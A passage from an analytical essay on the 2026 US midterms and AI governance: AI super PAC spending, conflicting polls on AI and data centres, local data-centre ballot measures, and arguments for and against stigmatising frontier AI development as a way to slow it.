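The win rates don't show that Leading the Future had more influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Suppose 38 of its 48 candidates each had a 98% chance of winning without its help, and the other ten each had a 40% chance. We would expect about 41 of the 48 to win even if its money had no effect.

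Just before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, while most had gone to the primaries. The total is also uncertain. The two networks' figures add up to $117 million, but a tracker quoted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The larger figure may include spending on other races, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's election for governor.

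The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but Stan notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not reject the policy. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote AI laws in their states, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

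Opposing Bores also led to a backlash against one of Leading the Future's donors. Brockman had planned to give the group another $25 million but backed out after the primary, when OpenAI employees objected strongly. This looks like a social sanction, and it shows that an AI company's employees can sometimes influence an executive's conduct without help from the law. However, it concerned a political donation, not a safety test, and Brockman had already given the group $25 million earlier in the year.

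Campaign money also does not guarantee how the winners will vote. Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, publicly supported state AI regulation although Leading the Future had helped him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". But even limited access to legislators can help a group that needs to stop a bill at only one veto point.

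### How 56%, 23% and 1% can all be right

News reports after the election gave very different figures for how much AI had mattered to voters, mostly because the pollsters asked different questions.

| Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How important AI and data centres were in the vote for Congress | 23% "crucial" and another 33% "major", or 56% together |
| How important the cost of living was in that vote | About 90% "crucial" or "major" |
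| The one issue that mattered most, in an October poll by *The New York Times* and Siena | Under 1% chose AI and data centres |
| What drove the vote, in a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal | 1% said AI |
| Issues in order of importance, in a Gallup poll | AI and data centres came tenth out of 11 |

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, gives the breakdown of the 56%. Voters could call any number of issues crucial or major. Someone who called the cost of living and corruption crucial and AI major would count towards the 56%, even if the price of petrol decided her vote. If asked for her single most important issue, she would not name AI. But the low figures don't mean AI was irrelevant, because a person's second or third concern can still help decide between two candidates.

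The AP Voter Poll's finding that about a quarter of voters called AI crucial comes from the same survey as the 23%, so it does not independently confirm that figure. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) explains that the research firm SSRS surveyed more than 100,000 voters for AP, NBC, CBS, CNN and other news organisations.

The question also combined AI with data centres, so people who feared losing control of AI and people who feared higher electricity bills could both have answered "crucial". Lau and colleagues claim that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI, but the poll cannot show that such a mandate extends to frontier safety.

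State figures suggest that the answers reflected a general mood more than local campaigns. Ohio held about half of the country's local votes on data centres, which were also a major subject in its Senate race. Yet the Cato Institute (2026) reports that 55% of Ohio voters called AI and data centres crucial or major, compared with 53% in Mississippi and 56% nationally.

### Votes on data centres

Local ballot measures gave people a more direct say. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 measures on data centres on 3 November, and the side favouring limits won 40. According to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The side favouring limits lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected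 an extra review for data centres and other developments. Other trackers counted slightly more measures but found the same pattern.

Many of the restrictions are binding rules, including five full bans and twelve partial bans. In Sunbury, Ohio, a ban on large facilities passed with 79% of the vote. Measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so these communities were not a random sample. In an October poll of Ohio adults, smaller majorities opposed building data centres in their own communities (55%) and supported legal restrictions (57%), according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

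### Four possible explanations

Public attitudes, the break-ins, support from AI companies and a general swing between the parties could each explain some of these results. The swing matters most in explaining the new Congress. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump", and about two-thirds of voters said his policies had fuelled inflation. Aidan Yao, an analyst at the Amundi Investment Institute, thought the election looked more like a referendum on AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

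If Yao were right, Republicans who disliked data centres should often have voted for Democrats, and Republican candidates who turned against data centres should have done better than other Republican candidates. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for their own party. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott lost even though he had said the state would stop issuing permits for data centres. Voters may not have believed him, since his opponent called it a pause "in name only". In *Fortune*'s tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, whichever side of the regulation argument the network was on, which a swing against the party explains better than attitudes to AI do.

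Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told a *Newsweek* webinar that the places with local restrictions on data centres did not differ much by party.

| Outcome | Public attitudes | Break-ins | Company support | Party swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Background concern, not a recent change | None; the laws came first | Strong, once the bills were weaker | None |
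| Illinois' SB 315 | Background concern | Probably too late | Unclear | None |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Background concern | Possible, alongside the end of the session | Unclear | None |
| EU AI Act | Possible for the duties on general-purpose models | None | Weak; many companies resisted | None |
| EU delay | Weak; the public favoured careful management | None | Strong | None |
| White House accord | Possible | Strong | Strong; six companies signed | None; it came before the election |
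| Democratic Congress | Probably small | Probably small | Small | Strong |
| Local limits on data centres | Strong | Weak | None; the industry opposed them | Weak |

The judgements in the table are rough, and more than one cause can be necessary. A company may support a modest bill because it expects public concern to produce a harsher one later. Public attitudes would then have influenced the law even if no legislator looked at a poll. Testing this would require knowing what executives expected when they decided to support SB 53, and companies seldom publish such discussions.

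Attitudes have most clearly affected the local measures, which voters could pass themselves without waiting for a committee, 60 senators or a president. The rules they passed govern land, electricity and construction.

### Is anger about electricity bills a norm about safety?

People in Ohio told WVXU they were worried about rising electricity costs, noise, pollution, water use and secrecy by local officials (*Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 2026). Angela Huffman, an organiser of the opposition to data centers in Upper Sandusky, said she did not oppose AI in general but objected to tax incentives for developers and to how little say residents had, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

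Some of the anger does seem to be about AI itself. In the CBS exit poll, people who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, told the same *Newsweek* webinar that people in his focus groups had called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry because the world seemed to be slipping out of their control. Data centres are among the few parts of the AI industry that people can see, so they may attract complaints that have little to do with the buildings themselves.

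These attitudes could be turning into a norm about how politicians should behave. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, after they approved a data centre for Meta. In a Pew survey, 58% of Americans said they disliked politicians who supported building data centres near their homes. Officials who see such results will expect voters to punish them for approving a project. This meets more of Bicchieri's conditions than anything in the polls on frontier AI, because it involves expectations about what others will do and a penalty for going against them.

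A norm about frontier safety would require people to expect something of the developers who train AI models, such as letting outsiders test the models before release. The industry does not seem to have taken the votes as such a demand. After the election, Infrastructure for America, a data-centre group, announced a voluntary pledge to be more open, invest in local communities and avoid straining their power and water supplies.

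Politicians may still use anger about data centres to win support for frontier rules. William Lawrence, a Democrat, won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning mainly against local data centres and also calling for a pause in AI development. His voters didn't have to agree with the pause to elect him, but he can now vote for one. Anger about data centres could therefore help a safety bill pass without creating any norm that would encourage compliance.

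The local rules themselves give developers no reason to be more careful. They range from bans and limits on energy use to compulsory public votes before construction, and they would keep out a developer that tests its models thoroughly as readily as one that never tests them.

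## What are the arguments for and against stigmatising frontier AI development?

Some opponents of frontier AI want the public to stigmatise the people who develop it. Stigma is a severe social sanction imposed on people for belonging to a group or trade, whatever they have done individually. It differs from opposition to a project, since a resident can vote to block a data centre without thinking any worse of the engineers who would have used it. It is also broader than a norm against releasing untested models, because stigma on frontier AI development would fall on careful developers as well as careless ones.

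### Could disapproval work faster than law?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that a moral backlash could delay artificial general intelligence more than regulation could. He thought most forecasts overlooked how much AI research depends on people who are used to high status and have no experience of being hated. If the public came to see their work as evil, friends and relatives would shun them, and many would move to fields such as cybersecurity or computer games. Investors would sell their shares in AI companies, and banks, law firms and cloud-computing providers would refuse to serve those companies.

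He expected the backlash to start with ordinary harms, such as lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and violence by people who misuse it. Unemployed lawyers and programmers would have the time and skills to organise. He also thought stigma would help enforce the law, because colleagues would report forbidden research and police would be willing to act. He pointed out that governments banned human cloning fairly easily once people found it repugnant. But hardly anyone stood to make money from cloning people, so those bans met little resistance.

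Critics objected that pornography thrives despite being stigmatised. Miller replied that a few people with a camera can make a film, while a frontier model needs skilled staff and large amounts of capital and computing power, so disapproval can hinder its development at more points.

Tobacco is a better comparison, because a few large companies dominate it. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), the economists Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that pension funds and similar institutions held fewer shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies than in comparable firms. Those shares also earned higher returns, though the risk of lawsuits may explain part of the difference. Investors who don't mind the stigma can buy the shares at lower prices, and the companies can still raise money, but at a higher cost. Miller's forecast requires a stigma so strong that people with skills or capital refuse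 to provide them at any price.

Another objection is that a small group that calls developers evil before most people agree may damage its own reputation more than theirs. Miller thinks most people already worry about AI and lack only the knowledge that they are in the majority, which would be a case of pluralistic ignorance. The 2026 polls support the claim that most people worry, but they do not show that worried people think AI engineers are bad people, a belief that stigma would require.

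### Three smaller effects of hostility

*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* makes the more modest argument that public hostility slows unsafe development without driving anyone out of the field.

First, stigma would encourage people who have some leverage to use it. American journalists attacked the big business trusts around 1900 partly because angry readers bought the papers, and their reporting helped Theodore Roosevelt break up the trusts. A whistleblower at an AI company would find it easier to speak if she expected the public to be on her side. This seems the most promising of the three effects because it raises the chance of detection, and any penalty deters less when violations are less likely to be detected.

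Companies would also say what the public wants to hear, and investors and campaigners could then hold them to it. ExxonMobil published reports on its climate risks in 2018 after years of pressure from investors. The obvious objection is that such statements commit companies to little. BP, which had used the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", announced in February 2025 that it would spend more on oil and gas and less on renewable energy. The post accepts that this happens but argues that the alternative was no change at all.

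The third effect is friction. The post argues that public opinion is better at stopping things than starting them, and that even a failed proposal shows companies that some ambitious official may try again. San Francisco and Boston, for example, banned their own agencies from using facial recognition. But friction protects whatever already exists, so it works against developers in a planning dispute over a new data centre and in their favour when Congress considers a new safety statute.

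### When the reward is larger than the sanction

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, doubt that professional and public disapproval can restrain the most powerful systems. They argue that governance below the level of the state works when people in the field agree on its purpose and when profit or national security does not outweigh the threat of social sanction. They expect profit or national security to outweigh that threat in the case of AI.

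Supporters of stigmatising frontier AI development use as their main example the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. Researchers had paused the work beforehand, and the rules shaped practice in the field for years. But the aim was always to let the research resume, and the scientists had little to gain by cheating. The field's disapproval did not stop He Jiankui from creating the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and a Chinese court sent him to prison the following year.

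The argument has the same form as Becker's, with disapproval in place of the fine. A developer goes ahead when

G > q × S

where G is its extra gain from going ahead, q is the chance that people whose opinion matters find out, and S is what their disapproval then costs it. Everyone knows which companies build frontier models, so q is close to 1 for the work as a whole, though it may be far lower for a secret project.

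Suppose stigma forces a company to pay each of 3,000 key employees an extra $500,000 a year, and to offer investors an extra five percentage points on $30 billion of capital. Each costs $1.5 billion a year, so S is $3 billion, less than 5% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026. A company that expected its next model to bring in an extra $10 billion a year would pay the $3 billion and continue development.

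Several things could reverse the inequality. If enough irreplaceable researchers refused at any salary, the project would fail and S would equal everything the company hoped to gain from it. An agreement that stopped rivals too would reduce G, since part of the gain comes from getting ahead of them or not falling behind. A law would add its own expected penalty to the right-hand side:

G > q × S + p × F

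Stigma that is too weak to work alone can still make a law more effective. If G is $10 billion and stigma costs $3 billion, the expected legal penalty has to exceed $7 billion instead of $10 billion. With a 50% chance of punishment, the fine has to exceed $14 billion instead of $20 billion.

Stigma may influence an employee's decisions even when it barely affects her employer's profits. For example, an engineer who earns $400,000 a year more in frontier AI than she could elsewhere will leave if her friends' contempt bothers her more than losing that money would.

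Governments are harder to influence than either. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Viennese workers marched for peace on May Day 1914, and that many of the same people marched for war three months later. They expect AI researchers to side similarly with their countries if international tension rises. But they think social networks have made professional sanctions easier to organise than they were in 1975.

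### If one company stops, does another continue?

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Social sanction worked inside the company, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

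Disapproval of a single developer can increase the number of developers. Some of OpenAI's most safety-minded staff left in 2020 and 2021 and founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI to build frontier models.

It would take longer for one country's developers to replace another's. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused, without enforcement elsewhere, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up.

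Stigmatising the whole field avoids part of this problem, because a researcher who leaves AI altogether does not strengthen a competitor. Suppose 20% of researchers everywhere quit. If progress is proportional to their number, five years of progress would take six and a quarter years, a delay of 15 months. If progress grows only with the square root of their number, because many of them duplicate one another's work, the delay would be about seven months. Neither delay would stop development, but campaigners who want time to pass a law might find either useful. The delay would be shorter if AI systems could do the missing researchers' work.

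### Who would leave, and where would the work go?

Stigma may most affect people who already have doubts. At a company with 100 researchers, 20 of whom would delay a release over a safety problem, stigma might drive out 15 of those 20 and only five of the other 80. The careful share would then fall from 20% to about 6%. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point about companies in his 2022 essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, arguing that campaigners have most influence over developers who already take the danger seriously, so they could hand the lead to those who don't.

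The evidence for this worry is thin. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products, and OpenAI disbanded the team. But he left over a dispute with his employer and then joined Anthropic, another frontier developer, so his case is weak evidence about stigma. The mathematician Alexander Grothendieck fits the worry better. He complained that his profession was too mild in disowning colleagues who worked with the military. He seems to have left mathematics partly over its links with defence, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, while mathematicians who had no objection stayed.

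People who disapprove can also stay and protest. Only about a dozen Google employees reportedly resigned over Project Maven, while thousands signed the letter against it. A norm of refusing particular acts keeps careful engineers in jobs where they can refuse, but a stigma on the whole occupation does not.

A second worry is that stigma would divide opinion by party. In the late 1990s, roughly half of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with only around four in ten Republicans. Party leaders had taken opposite sides by then, so campaigners' tone may have contributed little to the split. Concern about AI was still fairly common in both parties in 2026, and campaigners could lose that shared concern if opinion divided in the same way.

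A reader of *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* raised a related objection, that crude attacks on AI art had driven people to join an online forum that favours accelerating AI. The author replied that the forum had only about 13,000 members, compared with 3.7 million in a more general one. These figures don't show why anyone joined, but they suggest that any such reaction was small.

There is better evidence that stigma moves work abroad. In January 2012, the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, because too many European consumers, farmers and politicians rejected genetically modified crops. Farmers in the Americas went on planting them. AI development could also move, since attitudes differ widely between countries. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 80% of Chinese respondents said AI products excited them,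 compared with 34% of Americans. Moving a frontier developer would still be difficult, because it needs huge data centres and chips that the United States can refuse to export.

Hostility can also produce harmful rules. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Germany sped up the closure of its reactors. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that coal power and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* admits that some anti-AI messages will do more harm than good and that its author does not know which. It argues that a mistaken public rarely forces a bad law through Congress. Good laws face the same difficulty, so this argument makes stigma seem somewhat less dangerous but also less useful.

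### Condemnation without consequences

In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi makes a different criticism that applies to anyone who tries to build a norm by announcing it. Twenty-eight governments signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Further statements followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and none included any means of enforcement. Unlike the boy's false alarms in Aesop's fable, Floridi thinks the warnings about AI describe a real danger, but people stop listening because they have learned that nobody will act on them. Meanwhile the public assumes that someone is dealing with the problem, which reduces pressure for a law.

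He does not oppose all voluntary standards, since European data protection law grew out of decades of non-binding guidelines. He judges whether a standard is useful by looking for a date for review or expiry, a timetable for a binding successor, duties for identifiable parties, and some monitoring. He thinks a declaration with none of these is almost certainly a substitute for regulation, though even one with all four may fail.

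Floridi says his argument would be wrong if successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely. California may be a counterexample. In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and in September 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish them. This sequence does not prove that the promise helped, and Floridi is writing about international agreements. But it is easier to pass a law requiring something that companies have already said they will do.

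His criticism weakens the case for petitions and pledges more than the case for stigma, because a social sanction is itself a consequence. If several leading researchers turned down jobs at a developer that broke its promise, the next promise would be more credible.

### A treaty backed by public feeling

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement that would need both public attitudes and penalties to work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the computation that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost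 about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions at first, and other states might eventually disrupt their projects.

Limits on computing power would not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After four years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²², close to the level below which nobody would check. The draft therefore also bans some research, and a norm would help most with that ban. Inspectors can count chips, but they would rely on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers to find out what researchers are working on. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. A secret project would be much harder to staff and hide if most of these people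 thought it disgraceful.

The history of biological weapons shows why the draft does not rely on stigma alone. The 1972 convention banning them had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They think it would emerge if leaders understood the risk, and they propose starting with smaller steps such as confidence-building measures between governments. The drawbacks they list include losing America's lead, losing some benefits of AI, and the risk that governments abuse their new surveillance powers.

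### Would rival powers ever agree?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper written with AI assistance, argues that attempts to restrain AI development would not work, because a company or country gains by pressing ahead whatever its rivals do, either to win the race or to avoid losing it. He argues that national rules would push the work into less cautious countries, and that software is too easy to hide for an international ban to work. His main evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones to thousands a month within two years, despite earlier talks about controlling such weapons. But two countries already at war are a poor guide to what others might agree to in peacetime.

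Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear historical example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. For example, the governments that gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere could still test underground.

The best reply is that pressing ahead is the better choice only for a government that thinks the danger is small. In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace objected to treating AI as an ordinary arms race when winning might kill the winner too. Suppose a government values winning at 100 and avoiding a catastrophe at 10,000. If its rival has stopped, its own project adds two percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of 200, so it does better to stop as well. If the rival is racing, much of the danger already exists and its own project adds only half a point, an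 expected loss of 50, so it races.

In this example, as in the earlier one with a norm about safety tests, the situation is stable if both countries stop or if both race. For both to stop, each government needs to believe that the danger is real and that the other has stopped. Public attitudes could convince governments of the danger, but they would need verification to believe that the other side had stopped. Dasdan doubts that leaders will ever reach that point, because they see falling behind as certain and immediate and a catastrophe as distant and uncertain. There might be no definite proof of the danger until a disaster happens.

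He also points out that countries currently gain prestige from leading in AI, whereas making chemical weapons disgraces them, and that restraint can look like weakness. Prestige is part of G in the inequality above, so it gives developers another reason to go ahead.

Scientific work can lose its prestige over time. Fritz Haber directed Germany's poison gas programme in the First World War and still received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for 1918, for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Some scientists objected to the prize, but his work on gas had not ended his career. Governments banned the use of chemical weapons in war in 1925 but did not agree to ban their possession until 1993. The change took decades, and by Dasdan's own account these weapons were of limited military use, so governments gave up little. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether stigma could overcome the attraction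 of a technology that promises both wealth and military power.

### The factual disagreements

People who agree about how dangerous frontier AI is can still disagree about whether to stigmatise its development, because they make different predictions about how researchers, companies and governments would behave.

| Question | Main disagreement | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| How many key researchers would refuse frontier work at any salary? | Miller expects most to leave a stigmatised field; Emery-Xu and colleagues expect large rewards to outweigh disapproval | Rejected job offers, and the extra pay that unpopular developers have to offer |
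| Would the most careful people leave first? | Alexander's argument implies that pressure falls mainly on the careful; the Maven protesters mostly stayed | Anonymous staff surveys before and after a wave of criticism |
| How quickly would someone else replace a developer that stopped? | Scher and colleagues say about six months for China; a stigma that crossed borders would make it longer | The gap between leading American and Chinese models over several years |
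| Do non-binding declarations make laws more likely? | Floridi thinks most now make them less likely; California's law may be an exception | A comparison of promises that became law with those that did not |
| Can inspectors find secret AI development? | Scher and colleagues think so while it needs thousands of specialised chips; Dasdan thinks not | Trials in which one team hides a training run and another looks for it |
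| Will leaders believe in the danger before a disaster? | Scher and colleagues think they could; Dasdan doubts it | What governments give up after near misses, as well as what they say |
| Can prestige turn into stigma while the technology is still profitable? | Miller thinks so; the chemical weapons case cannot settle it | Recruitment and investment in other profitable industries before and after they lost public respect |
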